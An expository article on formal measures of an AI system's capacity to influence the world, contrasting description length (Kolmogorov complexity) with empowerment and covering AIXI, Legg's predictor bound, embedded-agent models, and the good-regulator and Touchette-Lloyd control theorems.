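# Measures of an AI system's capacity to influence the world: description length and empowerment

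## What does it mean to measure a system's capacity to influence the world?

An AI system's capacity to influence the world is the range of differences it could make to what happens around it. Researchers quantify this capacity with two families of measures. The first is based on the system's description length, which is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the system completely. Mathematicians mostly call this length Kolmogorov complexity and write it K. The second is based on how much the system can affect its surroundings. The best-known of these measures is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as the information capacity of the channel leading out from an agent's actuators, meaning its motors, speakers or whatever else it acts with.

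Description length and empowerment are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits, but description length measures the size of a program and empowerment measures control, so the two are not interchangeable. Distinguishing them requires a model of an agent acting on its surroundings, some of Shannon's information theory for empowerment, and some algorithmic information theory for description length.

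### The loop of agent and environment

Most of the measures model an agent (a robot, a program or a person) that exchanges signals with an environment, which is everything else. The agent sends actions and receives observations. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper that proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, adds a reward to each observation. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 for how good the agent's situation is. In the paper's example, somebody tosses two coins, and before they settle a player guesses how many heads will show. A player who guesses right wins the coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward.

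A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and it is the best one if the coins are fair, because one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A more elaborate policy would keep a tally and change its guess if the coins looked biased. A full description of a policy gives the probability of every action after every possible history of actions and observations.

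Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, assume only a finite set of at least two actions, a finite set of at least two observations, and two functions. The agent's function turns histories into probabilities of actions, and the environment's turns histories into probabilities of observations. These definitions are symmetric, so swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment. Somebody therefore has to decide where the system ends and the world begins before any number means much. A robot's casing more or less settles this. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that AI without a body needs a clear interface between agent and world before anyone can calculate anything.

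Salge and colleagues also distinguish the sensor reading from the state of the environment, which includes things the agent can't observe. At each step, the agent acts based on its reading and its memory, if it has one. The action changes the state, and the new state produces the next reading. If an agent knocks over a vase in the next room, it changes the state without changing anything it observes, so a measure of how actions affect sensor readings would miss the change.

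Finally, a measure of influence needs a horizon, the number of steps ahead over which influence is counted. *Universal Intelligence* notes that planning five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Similarly, an ordinary pawn move changes only two squares at the next step but may change the whole game forty moves later.

As a toy example, suppose a robot stands in a closed, dark room in front of a panel with four buttons. Buttons A and B both open the same door, button C turns on the light, and button D does nothing. In the simplest version, the robot presses one button once, the buttons never fail, and the robot's sensors then register the result. The robot has four possible actions, which lead to three possible outcomes: the door is open, the light is on, or the room is unchanged. This description doesn't specify the robot's policy, which could be the one-line rule "press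 D", a random number generator, or an enormous neural network trained to open doors.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, deals with probabilities. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The number of heads in two fair coin tosses is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. This is also the average number of yes-or-no questions a person needs to find out the number. If they first ask whether there was exactly one head, they need only that question half the time and a second question the other half.

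Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable tells about another, or the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Seeing one of the two coins reduces the uncertainty about the number of heads from 1.5 bits to 1, so the coin provides half a bit of information about the count. The count also provides half a bit about the coin, because mutual information is always symmetric. This symmetry is a problem when measuring influence, because a barometer and a storm share information even though the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Salge and colleagues therefore rely on interventions, setting the action from outside regardless of the circumstances and then observing what follows.

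A channel is any arrangement that gives each input its probabilities of various outputs. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Suppose a two-position lever controls a signal lamp without error. An operator who uses each position half the time sends 1 bit per pull, while one who chooses "up" nine times in ten sends only 0.47 bits. The capacity is 1 bit in both cases because it depends on the best possible use of the lever, not the operator's habits. If a fault makes the lamp show the wrong signal at random 11% of the time, the capacity drops to about half a bit, however the operator uses the lever.

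### Description length

Entropy is a property of a source of possible messages, so it can't measure the complexity of a single object, such as a particular program or robot. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, however complex the two messages are.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure for single objects. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program at all. The description length of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

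K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of ten thousand ones has a small K, because a short loop prints it and the number 10,000 takes only 14 bits to write down. A short program can also produce the digits of π, even though they go on forever without a visible pattern. A typical run of coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. On average, the two theories agree. If a program can compute the source's probabilities, the average K of the source's messages exceeds the entropy by at most the description length of the source plus a constant.

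The definition extends from strings to functions. A function's description length is the length of the shortest program that computes its value for any input, to any requested precision. A policy is a function from histories to probabilities of actions, so it has a description length too. The policy "always guess one head" has a very short description, while a policy that amounts to a huge table of arbitrary entries has a description about as long as the table. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) takes this view of control in general and models both the controller and the world it regulates as programs, each with its own K.

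Conditional description length, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. A file of a million random bits has a description length K of about a million bits, but given a copy of the file as input, the program only needs the instruction "print the input". In Ruffini's setting, the relevant quantity is K(W|R), the number of bits still needed to specify the world W once the regulator R is known. If K(W|R) is smaller than K(W), the regulator carries information about its world.

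K depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long. A LISP programmer can write a compiler that runs any Java program, and can then print the string with the compiler plus those 5,000 bits. So K measured in LISP is at most K measured in Java plus the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two values differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string.

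How reassuring this is depends on the size of the object. Grünwald and Vitányi concede that simply stating the exact K of a string is not very meaningful, and *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes values for short strings unstable. If two thermostat programs differ by fifty bits, their order might well reverse on another machine. Someone could also cheat by building a universal machine with a particular neural network wired in as a basic instruction, which would reduce that network's description length to a handful of bits. A value of K is therefore worth quoting only if the machine is an ordinary one, named beforehand.

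The more serious limitation is that no program can compute K. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could return K for any string. Put it inside a loop that runs through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is at least a million. The loop might add a thousand bits, and writing down "a million" a few dozen more, so the combined program is under 12,000 bits long. But it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K leads to the same contradiction, because one can raise the threshold to match, and a larger threshold takes hardly any extra bits to write.

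We can approach K from above by running all programs side by side, a little further each round, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x and stopped. This length never increases, and it eventually reaches K. In general, though, nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) attributes this to the halting problem, the fact that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

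The practical substitute is a file compressor such as gzip. The compressed file together with the decompressor is a program that prints the original, so its length is an upper bound on K. The literature does not quite agree on how close this bound is. Grünwald and Vitányi hold that for many compressors, and for most strings in a given set of interest, the compressed size is close to K. A web notebook with the same title as their chapter, *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), states that no algorithm approximates K and that gzip certainly doesn't. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, takes an intermediate position, counting compression-based methods among the field's practical successes but adding that their accuracy is hard to assess. The binary digits of π support the sceptics, at least for arbitrary strings. A general-purpose compressor finds no repetition in the first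 million digits and leaves the file about as long as before, although a page of code could generate them all. A compressed size is therefore safe to read as an upper bound, but the true value may be only slightly lower or far lower.

### Four meanings of "capacity to influence"

How much influence does the robot with the four buttons have? The question is ambiguous in at least four ways.

Someone might measure the robot's capacity by the number of bits needed to write down the program that chooses the button. This is description length, and it depends only on the system. The program stays the same length if the robot is moved to a room with no panel or its power is cut.

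Someone else might use "capacity" to mean what the robot's position would let any controller do. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. This does not depend on who is driving. Similarly, Salge and colleagues observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment is calculated as if the controller were free to choose any action, whatever its actual policy, and *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the result as a measure of the options "available and visible" to an organism. By this standard, a robot that always presses D has the same capacity as the best-trained robot, as long as both stand in front of the same panel with the same sensors.

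A third person might care which goals the robot could attain if it pursued them. That takes competence as well as a suitable position, because a robot that cannot tell button A from button D will not reliably get out of the room. *Universal Intelligence* uses this idea in its informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Its chess example shows how two players can differ in competence but not in position. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the ordinary game, would be useless until people reworked it, even though both would have the same legal moves at the same board.

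Finally, one can measure the influence the robot has actually exerted, which may not match its abilities. *Universal Intelligence* describes a player who gets $10 each time he answers "yes", unaware that a "yes" in the thirteenth round will get him shot. A sensible player has learnt by then to say "yes" every time, and dies, while a less capable player who never noticed the pattern happens to say "no" and survives by luck. Conversely, a robot may be able to open the door whenever it likes but never have done so. Measuring the robot's actual influence also requires knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. If a caretaker was already about to open the door from outside when the robot pressed A, the robot changed much less than its own sensors would suggest.

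## Can a short program have a large influence?

A program of a few lines can change a great deal, because the size of its effects depends on what it controls and how long it runs, and description length measures neither. Suppose someone rewires the four-button robot so that button A opens the sluice gates of a dam instead of a door. The rule "press A" stays the same length. A program that only copies itself onto two more computers can also be a few lines long, but if every new copy does the same, the thirtieth round produces over a billion copies.

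A program's description length limits how many different futures a person can choose between by choosing the program. This is easy to mistake for a limit on the program's influence.

### AIXI and AIXItl

Theory supplies the most extreme examples of capable agents with short descriptions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents AIXI, a design for an agent that should do well in any environment a computer could simulate. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so short explanations count most. AIXI applies these weights to programs for the environment. The value of a policy p after some history is

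V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p,q)

where the sum runs over all environment programs q that fit the history, and V(p,q) is the reward that p would still collect from q before the horizon. AIXI is the policy with the highest value. That is nearly the whole definition, and *Universal Intelligence* notes that Hutter once described AIXI in two pages.

No computer can run AIXI, though, because its sum has infinitely many terms and some of the programs in it never stop. As with K, an algorithm can approach the answer, but nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached it. Since no program computes AIXI, it strictly speaking has no description length, even though its definition is short.

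Its bounded version, AIXItl, is a real program. Hutter fixes three numbers: a maximum length l for the programs that AIXItl considers, a maximum number of computing steps t for each of them per cycle, and a length l_P for mathematical proofs. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks every string of l_P bits and keeps those that prove that some candidate never overestimates its reward. It discards candidates longer than l. Then, in every cycle, it runs each remaining candidate for up to t steps and carries out the action with the highest estimate, which the proofs guarantee is not too high.

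Hutter proves that, by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. The size of AIXItl grows only with the logarithm of l·t·l_P. Suppose l is 8 million bits, or one megabyte. Writing "8,000,000" takes 23 bits, and doubling the limit to two megabytes adds one bit. A very short program can therefore match every qualifying program of up to a megabyte.

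Each cycle of AIXItl takes on the order of 2^l·t steps, and for a one-megabyte limit the factor 2^l has 2.4 million digits. Doubling l takes one extra bit and squares this factor. The search through the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. The alignment researcher Yudkowsky writes that AIXItl needs only "an unphysically large finite computer", while AIXI needs an infinite one.

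Hutter also lists weaknesses unrelated to speed. A program may act well without being able to prove a good estimate, and AIXItl won't select it. AIXItl may also switch between programs halfway through a plan, and Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually hard. So although the theorem refutes the idea that a short program must be feeble, it doesn't show that a short program can do anything a long one can.

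### Running time and borrowed information

Hutter illustrates the gap between a program's length and its running time with RSA, the encryption method whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. A code-breaker without the private key can try every possible divisor until one works, and then decrypt the message as its intended recipient would. The code-breaker's program needs only a few lines of code, but it would never finish in practice with a key of realistic size. The recipient's program is also short, but it can decrypt the message in practice because it has the private key.

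Longer programs are often faster. Hutter mentions that both short, slow programs and long, fast ones can compute the digits of π. He concedes that AI researchers are right, in practice, to build in many special-purpose methods from the start, since these reduce the computation needed. The speed gained from length may be why capable systems tend to be large. *Universal Intelligence* observes that brute-force search already accounts for much of computer chess, and that it is hard to say what else simple algorithms will do on powerful machines.

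A program can also take in information it didn't start with. Hutter argues that nobody needs to build knowledge into AIXI, because a teacher can present it in the first few cycles. If μ is the environment and z is a textbook about it, then about K(μ|z) bits remain to learn once the agent has read z, which may be very few even if μ is complicated. A ten-thousand-bit learner with access to a library will soon hold far more than that in its memory, although its description length at the start is still ten thousand bits. This is why Hutter calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp".

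A short program may not have time to learn everything it needs. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops for good before it has had time to learn about recharging. Such a robot needs some built-in competence, just as animals need reflexes. He also takes seriously the possibility that evolution has stored information in our genes that even a clever short algorithm would take too long to rediscover.

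### A limit on the history

Hutter points out that a deterministic agent and a deterministic environment together produce exactly one sequence of actions and observations. Ruffini turns this into an inequality in which the description length of the world's output is at most that of the world and the regulator together, plus a constant. The following short derivation treats the world as known to isolate the agent's contribution. It adapts Ruffini's inequality and is not a published theorem.

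Let W be a program for the world, p the shortest program for the agent's policy, and N the number of steps. Write a simulator that takes W and N as input, runs p and W against each other for N steps, and prints the resulting history x. The simulator followed by p is then a program that prints x when given W and N. Its length is K(p) + c, where c is the length of the simulator and is the same for every agent and every world. The shortest program for x can't be longer than this one, so

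K(x | W, N) ≤ K(p) + c

If N is unknown, the program must include it. For a year of one-second steps, this adds only about 25 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. The simulator could instead print the state of the whole world at every step, so the bound also covers events that the agent never observes.

The bound limits how arbitrary a history can be, given the world, but not how much of the world changes or how much the change matters. Suppose a robot either pushes the first of a million dominoes standing in a row or doesn't. Someone who already knows the world can work out the position of every domino afterwards from "it pushed", so the collapse of the whole row has a very short description. Now suppose a robot lays out a million coins, heads or tails, in a fixed pattern that somebody once chose at random. Its program has to contain the pattern and is therefore about a million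 bits long, although nobody would care if the pattern were different.

The bound also depends on the world being deterministic. A two-line program can lay out the coins by rolling a die for each, and describing the result will take about a million bits, which come from the die. To restore the bound, one has to count the outcomes of the rolls as part of W.

### Counting the futures a designer can choose

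Capping a program's length limits how many futures its designer can choose among. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, for a total of 2^(n+1) − 1 programs of at most n bits. The designer installs one of them and lets it run. In a fixed deterministic world, each program leads to exactly one future, so the designer can choose among at most 2^(n+1) − 1 futures.

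This also limits empowerment when the action is the designer's choice of program. Without noise, a channel's capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs it can produce, so the designer's empowerment through the program is less than n + 1 bits. Noise can't raise this limit, because the output can't carry more information about the input than the input contains.

With ten bits, the designer can choose from at most 2,047 futures. With a kilobyte, the limit has more than 2,400 digits, so programs of any practical size leave an enormous choice, though the limit still excludes almost all possible futures. For example, a screen of a million black or white pixels can show 2^1,000,000 images, but if each program of up to a kilobyte draws one image, these programs can draw fewer than 2^8,001 of them. Those include a blank screen, a chessboard and the binary digits of π, but hardly any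 of the images that look like static.

The count doesn't rule out a catastrophe among the available futures. A designer with a very short program may well be able to cause something drastic, but can't freely choose what. The count also covers only what the designer puts into the program at the start. If the program accepts commands later, each one gives the designer more choice.

The program's own empowerment has no such limit. Suppose a program controls the million-pixel screen and its only rule is "leave every pixel black". Its description might be twenty bits long, but its empowerment over the screen is a million bits, because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing the actions. Most of the action sequences that count towards it could not come from a short program alone.

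A narrower measure could count only action sequences produced by deterministic programs of at most n bits without outside input. By the same counting argument, this measure would be below n + 1 bits. The bound no longer holds if the program can use a source of randomness. The rule "set each pixel by tossing a coin" is very short, but it gives the full million bits of mutual information between actions and screen, even though nobody has chosen the picture.

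### When a long program is unavoidable

One well-known result, from Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, seems to imply the opposite, that powerful agents must be long. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. He proves that any predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must itself have a description length of at least about n bits.

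To prove this, we can write a program that runs any given predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it guesses. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, because the predictor can't learn it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least about n.

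Legg also shows that n bits, plus a term of order log n, are enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of at most n bits that produce output forever. It runs all the programs of at most n bits in parallel and waits only until that many have produced the output it needs, so it doesn't get stuck waiting for programs that never will.

The theorem is about programs that learn all sequences up to some complexity. For a single sequence, the program's length may not matter. The rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence made of a random string followed by endless zeros, even if the random string is a billion bits long.

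An agent has to predict its rewards in order to pursue them, so Legg concludes that very powerful computable agents must be complex too. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, whose definition takes only two pages, because AIXI is not computable. AIXItl is computable and short, so there must be simple sequences that it can't learn. One is the sequence in which each term is the opposite of what AIXItl predicts. The obvious way to generate that sequence is to run AIXItl itself, which takes far more than the t steps that AIXItl allows any candidate program.

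This is typical of the sequences that require a long predictor. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates fast enough, which only requires that, from some point on, the nth bit arrives within 2^n steps. The remaining sequences are so slow to compute that Legg calls this "practically impossible". His theorem therefore gives no reason why a good predictor would have to be long in a world that runs on feasible computation. However, the short predictor in his proof is impractical, because after reading a hundred bits it has to run about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each, or some 10^60 steps in total.

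In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) proposes estimating how long a policy has to be for a particular environment by examining the policies themselves. He writes policies in a small programming language, compresses each program to estimate its K, and compares the estimate with the total reward the policy earns. An environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it, and difficult otherwise. His test environments are elementary cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell changes according to a rule about itself and its two neighbours, with an agent placed among the cells.

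Hernández-Orallo avoids measuring the complexity of the environment or of the agent's actions, because a very simple policy may succeed in a complicated environment. For example, if all the walls of a maze connect to the outer wall, anyone can get out by keeping one hand on the wall. Even if the maze is vast and the list of left and right turns looks random, this policy fits in one sentence. The history bound is also low, because the turns have a short description for anyone who has the map.

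### Agents that have to fit into the world

A real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment, which limits the length of its program. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best one for a given machine and task environment. Orseau and Ring go further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) and let the environment compute the agent. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau informally describes the idea as asking which initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, somewhere in a realistic world, would lead to the best future.

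*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) restates the model. At each step, the environment ρ produces the agent's next program, with probabilities that depend on all its programs so far. A utility function scores the series of programs, and the designer looks for the best starting program of at most l bits, where l is set by the machine that first runs it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the model needs this limit because the best starting program might be infinitely long if nothing is known about the environment.

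But l limits only the length of the starting program. The environment may produce a longer one at the next step, for instance if the agent obtains more memory and writes a larger successor. A block of l bits has 2^l settings, so the designer's choice of setting carries at most l bits of information, however large the successor becomes. If the world is deterministic, even a huge successor has a short description given the world, the starting program and the time that has passed.

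*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that this model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint in the interview, agreeing that the framework describes stones as well as agents and defending this as true to the real world. This generality is not a problem for the question of length, because the counting argument works for any block of bits, whether or not it is considered an agent.

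*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) studies the same situation from the agent's side. Its environments can simulate an agent of any finite capacity, but always have more capacity than the agent inside them. The paper uses them to study settings in which an agent makes the best use of its limited capacity by continually adapting, which is another way for a short program to make up for what it can't store.

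### Does the answer depend on the interpreter?

A program does nothing until some machine runs it. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that claims about the performance of software alone are therefore subjective. He writes f1 for the software, f2 for the interpreter that runs it and f3 for the world in which it pursues its goals. The outcome is f3(f2(f1)), so rating f1 by itself leaves out f2. Bennett calls this mistake computational dualism, after Descartes's division of a person into mind and body.

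The usual reply is the invariance theorem, by which changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant. This preserves the two limits above reasonably well. The history bound holds on every universal machine, although c may differ. The number of programs of at most n bits doesn't depend on the machine either, since it is a count of bit strings. But which futures those programs produce does depend on the machine. For any future that a program can bring about, someone could build a machine that brings it about in response to a single bit, so when n is small the limit is little help in identifying which outcomes to worry about.

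Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the reply fails for an agent's performance. They can choose weights that make AIXI imitate any computable policy almost exactly. If the policy is "always press D", the weights strongly favour an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses D, but never gives reward again once the agent presses anything else. AIXI with these weights presses D as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. It never tries another button, so it never gets evidence that pressing one is safe. The weights are legitimate because they still give every computable environment some probability.

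*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that enough prior knowledge makes it nearly irrelevant. This is a good answer for a predictor, which receives the same data whatever it guesses, but an agent's data depends on its actions, so an agent that never presses A doesn't find out what A does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can reduce the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts on it for a while.

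Another option would be to allow only "natural" machines. Hibbard (2008) argues that a formal measure of intelligence based on universal machines needs a restriction of this kind to be unbiased. One could require that a machine have a short compiler on an agreed reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

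Bennett proposes replacing program length with a measure he calls weakness. Among the policies that fit the examples, he prefers the one that rules out the fewest further possibilities. He argues that this depends on what a policy does, not on how it is written. His proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely and that the vocabulary for describing them is already fixed. His approach therefore depends on a choice of vocabulary instead of a choice of interpreter, though the choice of vocabulary may be easier to defend.

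His warning matters most when the interpreter is capable. A one-line script that forwards every question to a large AI model is a tiny program on a machine where the model is already running, but on a bare machine the program must also include the model. Both lengths are correct, provided that anyone who quotes the shorter one counts the model as part of the world.

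## How much must a system know about the world to control it?

A short program can have large effects without observing anything if the same action works in every situation. Control usually requires information about the world, because the right action depends on the world's state. A heater that is always on needs no sensors, but one that keeps a room at 20 °C in all weather has to respond to something that changes with the weather. Several theorems give the minimum amount of information about the world that a system's actions must carry to achieve a given amount of control.

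### Requisite variety and the good regulator

The oldest of these results is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. Suppose a disturbance can take eight equally likely forms, a regulator has two possible responses, and under either response different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then arise from at most two disturbances, one for each response, so at least four different outcomes will occur however well the regulator chooses. The regulator would need eight responses to hold the outcome constant. The entropy of the outcome is at least the entropy of the disturbance minus the entropy of the response, which here is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

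In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby made a stronger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* sets out what they actually proved. A regulator observes the state of a system and chooses a response, and these together determine an outcome. The regulator is "good" if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and doesn't randomise needlessly. They proved that a good regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

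The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the average of their entropies. If a regulator sometimes responds to a state one way and sometimes another, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture, and at least one of the two responses would give lower entropy if the regulator always used it. The exception is when both responses lead to the same distribution, in which case the randomness is unnecessary.

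A regulator can respond consistently to the world without containing a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the good regulator theorem would count even a policy that gives the same response to every state as a model. Ruffini reports similar complaints about the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that low entropy isn't the same as regulation, since it doesn't specify which value the outcome should have. Judged by entropy alone, a room stuck at 5 °C is as well regulated as one that stays at 20 °C.

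Later versions of the good regulator theorem fix part of this problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proved a version for a regulator that sees only part of the system and maximises expected utility, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves one for a regulator that minimises entropy. In both, a good regulator responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. It therefore behaves as if it calculated those probabilities, but the proofs don't show that anything inside it does.

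### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

A theorem that gave a number of bits would be more useful. Touchette and Lloyd prove one for a single step of control in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Their earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, stated the inequality.

Let X be the state of the world before the action, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The measure of control is the entropy reduction, H(X) − H(Y). A blind policy is one whose actions are independent of the state, so I(X;A) = 0. Blind policies can reduce entropy too, because some worlds do the work themselves. For example, a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Then every policy satisfies

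H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Each bit of entropy reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information between the action and the initial state.

To prove this, consider only the occasions on which the policy takes one particular action a. On those occasions the state has some distribution of its own, and the policy acts exactly like a blind policy that always chooses a. Since B covers all starting distributions, it covers this one, so the entropy falls by at most B. Averaging over all actions gives

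H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Knowing the action A can't increase the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and therefore at least H(X|A) − B. This means H(X) − H(Y) is at most H(X) − H(X|A) + B, which equals I(X;A) + B, where I(X;A) is the mutual information between X and A.

Ashby's law is a special case. If no fixed response gives two different disturbances the same outcome, blind policies can't reduce entropy and B is zero. Since I(X;A) is at most H(A), the entropy of the outcome must be at least H(X) − H(A).

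In some systems, each bit of information lets a controller remove a full bit of entropy. One of Touchette and Lloyd's examples is a controller that measures an object's position on a coarse grid and then moves the object towards a target by the measured distance. If the object is somewhere on a 64 cm rail and the grid has 1 cm cells, the measurement provides log₂ 64 = 6 bits. After the move, the object is within a 1 cm interval around the target, so its entropy has fallen by 6 bits. A blind controller can only shift every possible position by the same distance, which leaves them as spread out as before, so B is zero and the measuring controller reaches the bound exactly.

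### Guessing a five-bit string

In other systems, most of the information does little to improve control. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, analyses a game in which a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the original string. The player tries to minimise the output's entropy.

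A blind player does best by always guessing the same string, say 11111. The output is then 00000 whenever the computer picked 00000 or 11111, so 00000 has probability 2/32 and the other 30 possible outputs have probability 1/32 each. The entropy of the output is 4.94 bits, barely below the original 5.

Suppose the player sees the first k bits, copies them, and fills in the rest with ones. For k up to 4, the guess is right for 2^k of the 32 strings, so 00000 comes up with probability (2^k + 1)/32. With all five bits, the player is always right. In this game B is 1 bit. To reach it, the computer has to pick only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, while the player always guesses 11111, so that the output is always 00000.

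| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Upper limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The first two bits together improve the result by only 0.30 bits, although the theorem would allow far more, while the fifth bit improves it by 2.83 bits. In a task like this one, partial knowledge helps very little until it is almost complete. These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the gain from each additional bit.

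The gap matters to anyone who wants to use the theorem to infer how much a system knows from how well it controls its surroundings. Someone who sees the entropy fall by 2.17 bits can only conclude that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, when the true figure is 4. *Proof Explained* shows how to raise this lower bound by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player is always right and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, which proves at least 3 bits of information. The bound rises further if a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Blind players then can't reduce entropy at all, so B is zero, and the same test proves the full 4 bits.

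The theorem does not guarantee that a system with information about the world will use it to gain control. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the string, but never guesses right and does worse than a blind player.

It also covers only one step, while most control takes many. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) warns that if the inequality is extended by summing the mutual information between state and action at every step, some strategies can violate it, because it leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd propose a version that takes past actions as given and counts only newly gathered information.

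### How much can one observed bit unlock?

Wentworth asked a closely related question in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He conjectured that observing *n* bits lets a system perform at most *n* additional bits of optimisation. In his setup, the system receives a random goal and chooses its actions based on the goal and its observations. He measures optimisation as the mutual information between the goal and the outcome under the best possible policy. This resembles the capacity of a noisy channel whose sender can see some of the noise but whose receiver can't.

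His first example fits the conjecture. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 if the action differs from the hidden bit and 0 if it matches. Without seeing the hidden bit, the system can't change the probability of either outcome. Once it sees the bit, it can choose the outcome, so observing one bit allows one bit of optimisation.

However, Wentworth then found a counterexample, crediting a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who knows the password transmits about a million bits, while one who has to guess it has a 2^−50 chance of being right and transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimisation, so the conjecture is false. Wentworth suggests that one observed bit may be able to double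 the amount of optimisation, but doubling can't be the general limit either, because in the first example the amount rises from zero to one.

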